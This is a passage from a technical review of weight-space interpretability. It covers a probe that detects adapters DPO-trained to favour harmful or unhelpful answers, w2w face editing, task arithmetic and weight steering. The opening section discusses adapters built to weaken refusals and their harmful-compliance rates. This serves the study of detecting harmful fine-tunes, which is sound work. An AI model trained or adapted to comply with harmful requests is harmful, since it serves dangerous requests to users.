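The probe used three measurements for each layer: the size of the update, how evenly its strength was spread over the singular values, and how closely its output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. It separated every pair of categories in the test sets with an AUROC of 100%. The match in directions influenced its classifications by far the most. In a pilot study with six adapters, size alone could not separate the two DPO objectives.

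Perfect scores are weaker evidence with so few adapters. The test set for distinguishing harmful from unhelpful DPO training contained five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a classifier that ranked them at random would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

PCA provides better evidence for this comparison. Paul applied it to the complete updates of the DPO adapters without using labels. The first component held 20.6% of the variance and separated the two objectives perfectly, while the second was related to the length of training. A random ordering would separate eight adapters from six only about once in 1,500 tries. But the adapters for each objective shared a seed and training settings and differed mainly in the number of steps, from 50 to 2,000, so they are more like stages of one training run than independent examples. The two objectives also used different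 conversations, one set about harmlessness and the other about helpfulness, so the first component may reflect the subject of the conversations rather than the reversed preferences. Training more adapters on the same conversations without reversing the preferences would distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison between healthy and harmful adapters has the same weakness. All the healthy adapters were trained by imitation and all the trained harmful ones by DPO, so a probe could tell them apart by recognizing DPO. When Paul applied the probe to adapters he made without training, it rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. He concludes that a detector needs separate calibration for each method of producing adapters. But the adapters meant to weaken refusals made the language model produce incoherent text, so they aren't a good test of whether the probe would detect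 one that worked.

Paul then gave the adapted models 330 harmful requests and used a second language model to judge whether they complied. Models trained to favour harmful answers complied 26.6% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy models. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the probe's score and harmful compliance was 0.72.

This correlation mostly reflects the difference between two groups. Healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and DPO adapters near 0.999, so the probe gave little indication of which DPO adapters were more harmful. It also flagged adapters trained to favour unhelpful answers just as confidently, but these complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests, and longer training did not reliably raise this figure. Paul argues that this was the wrong test for these adapters because the requests measure harm, not unhelpfulness. That is a fair defence of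 the probe as a detector of unusual training, but a website using it to predict harmful compliance would get false alarms.

Among the adapters trained to favour harmful answers, the size of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Both increased with the number of training steps, so for this one kind of training, the size of the update indicates how much training the model received.

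Measurements of behaviour can also be wrong. The judge classified almost all the incoherent text as unsafe, while a stronger model, GPT-4o, found no harmful answers among 300. Including the adapters that produced this text would have raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.84.

### Other things a probe can pick up

Attributes that tend to occur together make the face results harder to interpret. Suppose 50 of 100 adapters are for men, 20 of whom have beards, and a probe can detect only whether the person is a man. A bearded man then scores higher than all 50 women and ties with the 30 men without beards. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for beards is (50 + 15)/80, or 81%, although the probe cannot detect beards. Measuring AUROC among men only would reveal this, because it would be 50%.

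Near-copies of training adapters in the test set can also raise scores. W2T's face collection avoids the most obvious kind, because each celebrity has only one adapter. The bird collection has about 12,000 adapters for 200 species, and birds of one species share many features. A probe that recognized the species could predict wing colour without using any information specific to wings. Reserving whole species for the test would show whether the probe works on species it wasn't trained on.

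Researchers can stop predictors from exploiting training settings by assigning those settings at random. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which is about detecting image generators specialized in harmful material without producing any images, does this in its controlled study. It draws each adapter's rank, learning rate, number of steps and number of training examples at random. It also tests on datasets left out of training.

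Random training settings work well when the label is a subject, because a high learning rate is then no more common for beards than for glasses. They don't help when the label is accuracy, because the learning rate affects accuracy directly and a probe can use signs of the learning rate in the weights to predict it. To find out whether weights contain information about performance beyond the effect of the settings, a researcher would have to compare adapters with the same settings and different training data.

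Even a probe with none of these problems may detect something the model doesn't use. Salama and colleagues could often tell from an adapter's weights how many images it was trained on, but an image generator doesn't need that number to draw a face.

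## weights2weights: editing a model by moving its weights

A fitted linear probe gives a direction in weight space. Researchers can add that direction to an adapter and check whether the model's output changes as predicted. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* did this in 2024 with the collection of about 65,000 face adapters. Dravid and colleagues call the space these adapters span weights2weights, or w2w.

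### From GAN latents to weights

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture in a single step. Moving the latent vector in a straight line can change one property of the picture, such as the age of a face. Grävinghoff and colleagues mention two ways to find suitable directions. InterFaceGAN fits a linear boundary between the latent vectors of pictures that have a labelled attribute and those of pictures that don't. GANSpace uses principal components and needs no labels.

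Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. It has no latent vector as convenient as a GAN's. But fine-tuning on pictures of one person stores that person's appearance in the weights, so Dravid and colleagues guessed that the weights could be used like a GAN's latent vector.

According to Snap Research on the project's website, the main difference between w2w space and a GAN's latent space is that a point in w2w space is a set of weights, while a GAN's latent vector gives an image. Editing an adapter therefore produces a new model that can draw the altered person in any number of scenes, instead of changing one picture.

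Developers train a GAN to turn any typical latent vector into a plausible picture, but the face adapters weren't trained to form a common space, so there was no guarantee that moving an adapter's weights would leave a usable model.

### How the collection was made

The researchers made each adapter from one photograph in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels such as "male", "bald" and "eyeglasses". They generated ten pictures from the photograph and used them to train a rank-1 adapter for Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for photorealistic portraits. They trained with DreamBooth, a method that links a code word to the person, as in "[v] person". DreamBooth also trains the model on pictures of other people that the model generated, so that "person" without the code word doesn't come to mean the new face.

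CelebA contains many photographs of the same people. Because a person can look very different from one photograph to the next, Dravid and colleagues treated every photograph as a separate identity. This gives each adapter a consistent subject, but it also means the collection has about seven adapters per person. To test editing, they held out all the adapters for 100 people, about 1,000 in total, so an edit that works on these people can't depend on near-copies in the training set.

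Each adapter has the labels of its original photograph. These labels could be wrong for the adapter if, for example, the synthetic pictures left out the person's glasses. Grävinghoff and colleagues found that none of the released adapters has the label "wearing hat", so these data can't provide a direction for hats.

Accounts differ on which layers Dravid and colleagues adapted. An attention layer computes queries, keys and values, and the match between queries and keys determines how much of each value it passes on. Dravid and colleagues write that they adapted only the query and value matrices in cross-attention, which brings in the text prompt. According to Grävinghoff and colleagues, the released adapters also change the query and value matrices in self-attention.

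The adapters released with *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* change both cross-attention and self-attention layers, so the edits don't work only through the model's response to the prompt. Each adapter has 99,648 numbers, which is exactly the 49,728 needed to adapt cross-attention at rank 1 plus the 49,920 needed for self-attention. The confusion about which layers were adapted may have arisen from an option in the released code that is named after cross-attention but adapts both kinds of layer.

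It also matters whether every adapter started from the same random A. Neither the paper nor the instructions released with the code specify this, but the success of the edits suggests that the starting values were not drawn independently for each adapter. At rank 1, reversing the signs of the starting values in A makes training end at (−B, −A) instead of (B, A). These are opposite points in weight space but the same model. If each adapter had its own random start, both points would be equally likely for every face, so the average position would be zero both for faces with glasses and for faces without them. No linear direction in the flattened factors could then separate the two groups better than guessing, and the edits would fail.

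This agrees with Putterman and colleagues' finding that a network given flattened factors from different random starts learned nothing useful about new celebrity adapters. It also means the w2w directions probably wouldn't work on a face adapter that someone else trained, even for the same base model, unless that adapter had the same starting values.

### From labels to a direction

To find the direction for glasses, Dravid and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

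1. Subtract the average from each of the 99,648 weights and divide by its standard deviation, so that weights with a large range don't dominate.
2. Run PCA and keep the first 1,000 components. Each adapter i is now a list βᵢ of 1,000 scores.
3. Find the list n whose products with the scores best match the labels yᵢ, which are 1 for glasses and 0 for no glasses. This is ordinary least squares, which minimizes Σ(yᵢ − βᵢ·n)².
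4. Convert n back into a change to the 99,648 weights.

The edited adapter is θ + tn, as before. A positive t adds glasses and a negative t removes them.

The least-squares answer has a simple form, because principal component scores are uncorrelated across the collection. The entry of n for component k is

nₖ = cov(βₖ, y) / var(βₖ),

where cov(βₖ, y) measures how strongly the score varies with the label, and var(βₖ) is the variance of the score. If a component has variance 4 and its covariance with glasses is 0.4, its entry is 0.1. A component far down the list, with variance 0.01, gets the same entry from a covariance of only 0.001, which could easily be a coincidence.

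The number of components affects how well an edit isolates an attribute. The researchers compared directions for a goatee based on the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000 components. With 100, the edit relied on other cues, such as skin colour, probably because so few components can't isolate a small beard. With 10,000, it could also change eye colour or clothes. The edit based on 1,000 looked best, but the researchers judged this by eye and illustrate it with one attribute, so the best number may be different for others.

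Several edits can be added together. In one example, adding three directions gave a person flat eyebrows, bangs and straight hair, and the changes persisted across random seeds. Adding a Pixar-style adapter to a face adapter produced the same person in that style. Adding two face adapters produces a blend of the two faces rather than two people, because both adapters lie in the same space.

A diffusion model sets an image's overall layout early in generation and its details later, so starting with the original weights and switching to the edited ones partway through can preserve the layout. In one picture of a man with a dog, the edit was meant to make the man chubby. Switching later preserved the dog's face better but made the man less chubby.

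### Comparison with prompts and Concept Sliders

Dravid and colleagues compared their edits with two alternatives. One adds the attribute to the prompt, as in "chubby [v] person". The other is Concept Sliders, a 2023 method by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues that trains a separate LoRA adapter for each attribute on contrasting prompts or pairs of pictures. Scaling the adapter up strengthens the attribute, and reversing its sign weakens it.

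The tests used held-out people, with the same prompts and random seeds before and after each edit. There were three measurements:

- *Identity:* the similarity of the faces before and after the edit, according to FaceNet, a face-recognition network. Higher is better.
- *Side effects:* LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Lower is better.
- *Match to the edit:* how well the picture fits a caption describing the edit, according to CLIP. Higher is better.

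| Edit | Measurement | Prompt | Concept Sliders | w2w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Identity | 0.39 | 0.33 | **0.45** |
| Gender | Side effects | **0.30** | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Gender | Match to the edit | 1.98 | 3.50 | **4.13** |
| Chubby | Identity | 0.29 | 0.33 | **0.45** |
| Chubby | Side effects | 0.41 | 0.38 | **0.36** |
| Chubby | Match to the edit | 1.12 | **2.21** | 2.16 |
| Narrow eyes | Identity | 0.52 | 0.53 | **0.72** |
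| Narrow eyes | Side effects | 0.32 | 0.30 | **0.19** |
| Narrow eyes | Match to the edit | 0.17 | 0.01 | **0.59** |

w2w has the best score in seven of the nine rows. It comes second for side effects of the gender edit and for the match to "chubby", but both differences are much smaller than the reported margins of variation. Some of its leads are also small by this standard, such as 0.45 against 0.39 for identity in the gender edit, where the margins are about 0.09. The results for narrow eyes are the clearest.

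An edit that did nothing would score perfectly on identity and side effects, so these scores mean little without the third measurement. Concept Sliders and w2w matched "chubby" about equally well, but w2w preserved the face better. For the other two edits, w2w had the best match and the best identity score. Its advantage therefore doesn't come from making weaker changes.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers tested many attributes but give numbers for only three. They also tested the two weight-editing methods at a single strength, based on how far the most extreme training adapter lies along the direction. Concept Sliders made one man cartoonishly chubby and baby-like, and might have done better with a smaller step. The sliders were trained only on text prompts, and the researchers applied them to personalized models, which Concept Sliders wasn't designed for.

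An identity score of 0.45 is also not very high. In a separate test of how well models reproduce a person from a photograph, Dravid and colleagues describe a score of 0.43 as poor. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the tests compare different pictures and a successful change of gender or weight has to alter the face. Still, "identity preserving" is best read as preserving identity better than the alternatives do, not as leaving the person fully recognizable.

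A user study avoids some of the problems with automatic scores. Twenty-five people each saw ten sets of pictures and chose between pairs of edits based on whether the person was still recognizable, the edit matched its description and the rest of the picture stayed the same. They preferred w2w to Concept Sliders 71.6% of the time and to prompting 87.2% of the time. Each choice combined all three criteria, so the results don't show which one mattered most.

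The methods also require very different amounts of computation. A slider takes one training run per attribute, while w2w needs a large collection of trained adapters before it can add each new labelled attribute with a single least-squares calculation. Manor and colleagues (2026), in *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs*, object to the need for 65,000 separately trained adapters. Dravid and colleagues report 220 seconds for a comparable training run on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, training the whole collection on one processor would take about 4,000 hours, or more than five months.

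Later methods find directions without such a collection. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one small adapter and changes its sign to switch lights on or off in pictures. *SliderSpace* (2025) looks for several directions at once, without naming them in advance, to capture the main ways a model's pictures for one prompt can vary.

### What the edits establish

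The edits support the third of the four claims, that moving the weights along a direction changes a chosen property. The researchers changed the weights, generated pictures from the same prompts and seeds, and saw the predicted differences in people whose adapters were not used to find the direction.

The w2w directions are also better evidence of structure in weight space than Concept Sliders are. A slider is trained to produce the desired effect, so its success shows that some change to the weights can produce it. But each w2w adapter learned only one face, and none learned the difference between wearing glasses and not wearing them. The glasses direction comes from comparing these separately trained adapters, so its success indicates that training on different faces had already moved the weights in consistent ways, at least in adapters made with the same procedure.

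Grävinghoff and colleagues obtained a similar result from a sample of the released adapters. They used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a direction for baldness directly to the raw weights. Moving an adapter along this direction made the hairline recede gradually until the person was bald, while the expression and skin tone stayed much the same. They got a comparable edit from a learned nonlinear representation of the adapters. This is a partial replication, since they used the same collection and labels but a different fitting method.

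The main missing control is a step of equal length in a random direction. It would show how much of the loss in identity comes from moving the weights at all, and how much comes from changing the attribute. Its absence doesn't cast much doubt on the edit's effect on the attribute, because a random change to 99,648 weights is very unlikely to narrow a person's eyes and do little else.

The edits don't establish the strongest claim, that the weights explain how the model computes its output. The direction for narrow eyes changes the query and value matrices of the attention layers in all 16 blocks, and nobody has traced how these changes combine to alter the eyes. Someone can use the direction reliably without knowing which layers matter or what the altered queries respond to.

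### Directions that change several things

The main directions of variation each change more than one attribute. When Dravid and colleagues moved adapters along the first principal component, age, hair colour and hairstyle all changed. The second component changed gender and skin complexion, and the third changed age, complexion and facial hair. They therefore needed labels to find a direction for a single attribute.

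This also happens outside weight space. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) represents each face by several lists of numbers, called identity tokens, and applies PCA to them. When PCA was applied to all the tokens combined, the components changed age smoothly but often altered several parts of the face together. Some components controlled a single feature, such as eye colour, when PCA was applied to one token at a time. A similar experiment with adapters would run PCA separately on the weights of each layer.

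Labels reduce the mixing but don't eliminate it, because attributes such as beards and maleness often occur together in CelebA. To test whether more data helps, Dravid and colleagues fitted directions to different numbers of adapters and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of directions, ignoring the sign. The similarity fell on average as they added adapters, and it fell for "male" and "beard", "young" and "bald", and "black hair" and "pale skin".

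More adapters should help separate beard from gender because least squares fits whatever distinguishes bearded from beardless faces, and a larger collection has more faces in which the two attributes don't coincide, such as beardless men. But adding photographs from the same source doesn't change how often the attributes occur together. Cosine similarity also measures only the angle between directions, so an edit along one may change both attributes even if the directions are at right angles. A researcher could check this by adding a beard to many faces and measuring whether they also look more masculine.

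The released code includes a function that subtracts from one direction the part it shares with another. For example, if the beard direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the male direction is (1, 0), the function changes the beard direction to (0, 0.6), which is at right angles to the male direction. This works well only if the male direction is accurate. If that direction also includes short hair, the correction will change how the beard edit affects hair length.

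Some labels are questionable too. Grävinghoff and colleagues point out that several CelebA attributes are annotators' judgments rather than observable properties, so fitting a direction to one turns a cultural judgment into an adjustable setting. A successful edit along such a direction shows that the adapters reflect how the annotators used the label.

### New faces without new training

Dravid and colleagues also made new adapters by independently drawing each principal component's score from a normal distribution with that component's mean and standard deviation. PCA guarantees only that the scores are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence, but the first three did look roughly normal and independent.

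The resulting models generated realistic faces that stayed consistent from picture to picture. The new faces shared some features, such as the jawline or eye shape, with their nearest neighbours in the collection, but weren't copies. The evidence is a set of selected examples, so it doesn't show how often sampling produces a poor face or how varied the faces are.

Inversion finds an adapter that reproduces a given photograph. Instead of training all 99,648 weights, the researchers adjusted the scores of the first 10,000 principal components until the model could accurately remove noise from the photograph. They tested this on 100 faces from FFHQ, a different set of photographs, and compared it with ordinary DreamBooth training:

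| Method | Training pictures | Numbers trained | Time | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | one photograph | 99,648 | 200 seconds | 0.43 |
| w2w inversion | one photograph | 10,000 | 55 seconds | 0.64 |
| DreamBooth | several pictures per person | 99,648 | 220 seconds | 0.69 |

With one photograph, w2w closed about four fifths of the gap between the two DreamBooth results. But the several pictures in the last row were generated from a single photograph, like those used to build the collection. Someone with one photograph could therefore also use the better-scoring method, although it takes longer and its pictures tended to look less realistic.

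w2w also scored slightly higher than two other methods that start from one photograph, Celeb-Basis (0.60) and IP-Adapter FaceID (0.62). In a study with 20 people, participants preferred w2w to these methods 86.6% and 77.2% of the time. They considered the variety of the pictures and how well they matched the prompt, as well as the likeness.

Restricting training to the w2w space may help because the space makes plausible faces more likely, or because training fewer numbers lowers the risk of memorizing the photograph. Training in a random 10,000-dimensional space would help distinguish these explanations. Inversion improved as the researchers built the space from more adapters, which suggests that the contents of the collection matter.

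Inverting paintings and cartoons also suggests that the space is biased towards realistic faces. The resulting models drew realistic people with some of the original's features, such as its hairstyle or nose shape. This helps turn a cartoon into a plausible person, but it also makes the method fail on faces with features that are rare in the collection. For those faces, inversion finds the nearest face that the space can represent.

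A thousand components were enough to edit labelled attributes, but inversion needed about 10,000 to reproduce a particular person consistently. With 20,000, the model memorized the photograph. The 39 attributes that vary in the collection can supply at most 39 independent directions. Most of what distinguishes one face adapter from another therefore has no label, although much of it may be ordinary detail, such as the exact curve of a nose.

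### Dogs and cars

Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure with adapters for 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car. For the dogs, they generated the training pictures with Stable Diffusion and used GPT-4 to label each breed, for example by whether it has wavy hair. In the published examples, moving the weights made a small golden retriever bigger and turned a red van into a sports car.

These examples suggest that the method isn't limited to faces, but the evidence is much weaker. There are no scores, user studies or comparisons with other methods. The collections are also very small for fitting directions in a space with 99,648 dimensions. If no adapter is an exact combination of the others, a linear classifier can separate 120 adapters perfectly under any labels, even random ones. A good fit to the labels therefore wouldn't show that a direction is meaningful, so the only evidence is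 the edited pictures. A stronger test would find a direction using some breeds, apply it to others, and have people who don't know which edit was intended describe what changed.

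## How linear and how stable weight directions are

The face edits assume that a property corresponds to a fixed direction in weight space, and that moving along it works from any adapter and for a range of step sizes. This assumption could fail if a long step stops having the expected effect, if two edits interfere with each other, or if an old direction no longer matches the property after further training.

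### Adding and subtracting skills

In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which uses the whole weight update from fine-tuning as a direction. Adding the updates for several tasks to their shared base model produces one model that can do all of them, and subtracting an update makes the model worse at that task. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline in the setting that favours it, where all the task models are fine-tuned from the same base model.

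The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output changes almost linearly:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

where θ₀ is the base model, τ the update and ∇f the list of how fast the output changes with each weight. The effects of two updates would then simply add up. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. Raising each weight by 0.1 changes the output for x = 1 from 1 to 1.21, close to the 1.2 that the linear formula predicts. Raising each by 1 changes the output to 4, but the formula predicts 3.

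Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this explanation in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, using versions of CLIP fine-tuned on eight image-recognition tasks, such as reading digits and identifying cars. They added all eight updates to the base model and, separately, to its linear approximation. They also trained new updates for the approximation. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight tasks.

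| Model | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Base model plus the eight updates | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Linear approximation plus the same updates | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Linear approximation plus updates trained for it | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The same updates performed 10 to 14 points worse in the linear approximation, even though the researchers chose the best step size for each case. Linearity alone therefore can't explain task arithmetic in ordinary networks. It does help, since updates trained for the approximation gave the best results.

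Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a weaker condition called weight disentanglement, in which each update changes the model's output only for inputs from its own task. Adding the digits update must not change the answers about cars, but its effect on digits can be nonlinear. They measured violations by counting how often adding a second update changed the model's answers on the first task. Such changes were rare close to the base model and more common when both updates were scaled up beyond their trained size (a scale of 1). The best scale for the updates was usually below 1.

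Subtraction wasn't perfectly selective either. Subtracting a task's update from the smaller model cut average accuracy on that task from 48.4% to 24.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, from 63.4% to 60.7%. The researchers had limited the step size to keep at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy.

A shared starting point isn't enough for weight updates to work when added together. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model from random weights instead of pretrained ones, and it reached 48.5% on single tasks. Adding the eight updates gave only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. They conclude that weight disentanglement develops during pretraining. Training probably also moves random weights farther than pretrained ones, which could contribute to the failure.

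*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found a related pattern in activations. The features of a model with two updates were approximately the sum of the features of two models with one update each. The paper does not explain why adding features produces a model that can do both tasks.

### Steering language models through their weights

Researchers have also used weight directions to change a language model's general behaviour. Scaling the personality adapters in *Persona Cartography* could strengthen, weaken or invert their effects. *CreativityNeuro* steers a model's weights, without training data, to make its answers to open-ended questions more varied. It raised scores on the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test based on choosing unrelated words, by up to 14 human percentile points.

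A gain like this could come from changing the weights in a particular direction or from disturbing them in any direction. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a control that separates the two explanations in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*. They studied a published change to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Another language model had inspected Qwen's weights and designed the change, which removes a direction associated with repetitive loops from two weight matrices.

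The researchers tested the weight change on 128 questions about whether a landmark is ahead of, behind, left or right of an observer, and on 200 StepGame questions, which give a series of statements and then ask for the relative position of two characters. They then randomly shuffled the values of the weight change within each matrix and tested the model again. Shuffling moves the values but preserves the overall size of the change.

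| Weights | Landmark questions correct (of 128) | StepGame questions correct (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 38.3 |
| With the change | 28.3 | 67.3 |
| With the change shuffled, two tries | 1 and 3 | 39 and 40 |

The first two rows are averages over three runs. Shuffling removed almost all of the gain, so the effect depends on how the numbers are arranged.

The change mainly stopped the model from looping. The original model scored 0 on the landmark questions because it almost never finished its reasoning before reaching the length limit. The changed model still got fewer right than the 32 out of 128 it would have gotten by always giving the same answer, so the control doesn't show that its spatial reasoning improved.

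Shuffling an update's entries can also change its singular values, not just its direction. For example, the rank-1 update with rows (2, 6) and (0, 0) has one nonzero singular value, 6.32. Shuffling it can produce the rows (6, 0) and (0, 2), which have the same overall size but two singular values, 6 and 2. A stricter control would keep the singular values and replace only the input and output directions with random ones. If that also removed the gain, the low-rank structure alone couldn't be responsible.

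Yang and colleagues also trained rank-1 LoRA adapters on worked solutions to both kinds of question. The adapters were right 100% and 98.8% of the time, but the model lost an unrelated ability. With the published change, it answered 94% of questions about which of two points on a map is closer to a third. With the adapter, it answered almost none, and responded with directions such as "upper-right" instead of naming a point. This is a clear failure of weight disentanglement, since the adapter affected much more than its own task. A low-rank update can affect many kinds of input even though it uses few directions in each matrix.

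### Noise and edits in the face adapters

Grävinghoff and colleagues tested how far a face adapter can move in a random direction before it stops working. They added random noise to all its weights, scaled to a fraction of the collection's standard deviation. They did the same to the compressed codes their neural network made from the adapters, then turned the noisy codes back into adapters.

| Noise | Added to the weights | Added to the codes |
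|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | mostly recognizable, with some detail lost | essentially the same person |
| 0.75 | mostly texture, no longer a face | clearly recognizable |
| 1.0 | only noise | a distorted or different face |

The codes are more robust at least partly because the decoder, the half of the network that turns codes back into adapters, learned to reproduce only face adapters. It tends to produce something close to a face adapter even from a damaged code. This helps with generating new adapters, but editing doesn't require the codes, since the baldness edit worked about as well directly in the weights. Converting an adapter to a code and back also noticeably changes the pictures it generates, even without an edit.

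The noise may be harsher than its stated size implies, because the researchers scaled it by one standard deviation for all 99,648 weights. Suppose half of the weights have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other half 1.4. Their combined standard deviation is about 1 if both groups have the same mean, so noise of 0.75 is about half the standard deviation of the second group but almost four times that of the first. Scaling the noise separately for each weight would be a fairer test of how fragile the adapters are.

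Grävinghoff and colleagues fitted directions for four more attributes in the codes and compared the quality of each edit with how well its direction predicted the attribute in held-out adapters. "Male" and "eyeglasses" had the highest AUROCs and the cleanest edits, although the "male" edit changed hair length, jawline and facial hair together. The "gray hair" edit had a milder effect. "Oval face" had a much lower AUROC, and its edit was barely visible. These results suggest that a probe's accuracy can help in choosing directions for editing, but they cover only a few attributes, and the edits were judged by eye.

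The AUROCs are probably too high because the researchers split the collection by adapter rather than by person. If they sampled at random, about 40% of test adapters would have at least one near-copy in the training set.

A few directions don't describe most of the collection either. Even 256 components hold only 40.9% of the variance in the codes. Drawing new codes from these components still gave clearly different people, whereas drawing every coordinate independently gave nearly the same face each time, because independent draws discard information about which features occur together. But understanding all 256 components would still leave more than half of the variation unexplained, though some of it may come from accidents of training that don't affect the pictures.

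### Why an edit can work when noise fails

An edit moves the weights entirely along one direction, such as the one for glasses. A random step of the same length is spread over all 99,648 dimensions, so it typically moves only 1/√99,648, or about 0.003, times as far along that direction. The random step would have to be about 300 times as long to match the edit, and nearly all of it would change other things.

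The edit direction is also a combination of differences between trained adapters, because ridge regression builds it as a weighted sum of the training adapters after subtracting their average. The 5,734 training adapters can differ along at most 5,733 independent directions, or about 6% of the dimensions of weight space. A random step therefore has about 94% of its squared length in directions along which none of these adapters differ. Their training gives no evidence that a model moved in those directions would still draw faces.

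A small example shows why ridge regression avoids those directions. Suppose there are three weights and only two adapters, (1, 0, 0) with glasses and (0, 0, 0) without. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 5, −2) both separate the adapters perfectly and make the same predictions, because the second and third weights are zero in both adapters. But adding (1, 5, −2) to an adapter would also change those two weights, which nothing in the data links to glasses. Ridge regression penalizes length, so it sets the second and third entries of its direction to zero.

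The fitted baldness direction isn't unique. Grävinghoff and colleagues had 5,734 adapters, each coded as 79,872 numbers, so countless directions fit the labels equally well, as they acknowledge. A successful edit therefore shows that this direction changes baldness, but not that it is the only one that does. A researcher could test its stability by fitting it separately on two groups of people and comparing the resulting directions and edits.

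Grävinghoff and colleagues blended two faces by moving in a straight line from one adapter's weights to another's, and got recognizable faces all the way. If their standard deviation mainly reflects differences between adapters, two adapters are typically about 1.4 times as far apart as noise of 1.0 moves an adapter. The halfway point is then about 0.7 from each, almost as far as the noise that turned most faces into texture. This rough comparison suggests that the direction of a step matters much more than its length. The w2w experiments still lack a more direct control, which would compare noise with an attribute edit of the same length.

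Trying many random steps and keeping the best can improve a model, provided the steps are small enough for their effects to be nearly linear. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) proved in *Recoverable but Not Stationary* that this doesn't depend on the number of weights. If every weight gets independent noise of size σ, the step typically moves a distance σ along any chosen direction. In larger models the whole step is longer, which exactly offsets its being spread over more dimensions.

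Larger steps fail because of curvature, the part of the effect that the linear formula leaves out. Doubling the noise doubles the linear gain but roughly quadruples the effect of curvature, which also accumulates over all the weights. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, the linear part was largest relative to curvature at a noise size of about 0.0001. Choosing the best random steps of this size and combining the resulting models' answers raised accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions by roughly 10 percentage points. Larger random steps made the model worse. On ARC-Easy's science questions, curvature outweighed the linear part at every noise size, and the search found no useful steps.

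A weight direction that is linear for small training steps can also be a poor guide to how larger steps change activations. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took one training step on true and false statements and measured how it shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the later layers, the shift had a cosine similarity of up to 0.58 with a steering vector made by subtracting the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. Adding either the shift or the steering vector to the unchanged model's activations had similar effects. With a training step ten times as large, the similarity collapsed.

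### Directions that change during training

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also asked whether each task has a fixed set of directions that stays useful as training continues. They trained a small network (about 500,000 weights) to copy, reverse, sort and add digits. They then trained it on only one of these tasks until it forgot at least one other, and briefly retrained it on all four. The change in weights during this last step is known to restore the forgotten skill.

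At any one moment, most of the variation in a task's gradients lay along two to eight directions. These directions span what the researchers call the local task plane, although it can have more than two dimensions. If the plane were fixed, training restricted to it should restore the forgotten skill. After recovery with unrestricted training, the network got 30% of the answers right. It got 10% when training was restricted to the plane measured just before recovery, and 7% when training was restricted to the plane from before the forgetting.

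The plane itself had turned. Within 100 training steps, its overlap with the starting plane fell to between 0.12 and 0.17, where 1 means the same plane and 0 means planes at right angles. Random planes would overlap far less, so the new directions were still somewhat related to the old ones.

In the small network, training on one task cut accuracy on the worst-affected other task by 56 to 95 percentage points, even for pairs of tasks whose planes had an overlap below 0.10. A small angle-based overlap at one moment therefore doesn't rule out interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes nearly orthogonal task directions as critical for adding updates successfully, but adding two finished updates isn't the same as long training.

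The researchers repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters for two small language models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. They measured what share of the recovery movement's squared length lay within each of several sets of directions. They also tried random steps within each set and recorded the improvement from the best step.

| Directions | Share of the recovery movement | Best random step |
|---|---|---|
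| First 10 recovery steps | about 77% | +16.5 points |
| All recovery steps | 100% | +13.4 points |
| Task plane just before recovery | about 15% | +2.3 points |
| Task plane before forgetting | under 2% | – |

The first ten steps are part of the recovery movement, so they necessarily contain some of it. They would have contained 20% if all 50 recovery steps had been equally long and at right angles to one another. The measured share was 77%, so the later steps mostly continued in directions that the early ones had already used. Random steps in these ten directions also did better than steps spread over all the recovery directions, because fewer of them were wasted. However, these directions can't be read from the forgotten model alone, because someone has to start the recovery to find them.

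One adapter result conflicts with the case against fixed planes. Restricting the adapters' training to the local task plane improved accuracy by 5.2 points, almost as much as unrestricted training did (6.0 points). Restricting it to the recovery directions improved accuracy by only 1.2 points, even though these directions contained the whole recovery movement. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko report this result in an appendix and draw no conclusions from it, because restricting training to fixed directions changes its path. The small network's figures of 30%, 10% and 7% have the same weakness because they come from the same kind of test, so the measured turning of the plane and the random searches are better evidence that task directions change.

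The pattern is also less certain in larger models. In a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen, the gradients varied along fewer directions than random noise did when measured the same way. In a 7-billion-weight version, the gradients and the noise varied along nearly the same number of directions, so that number could be low only because too few gradients were measured.

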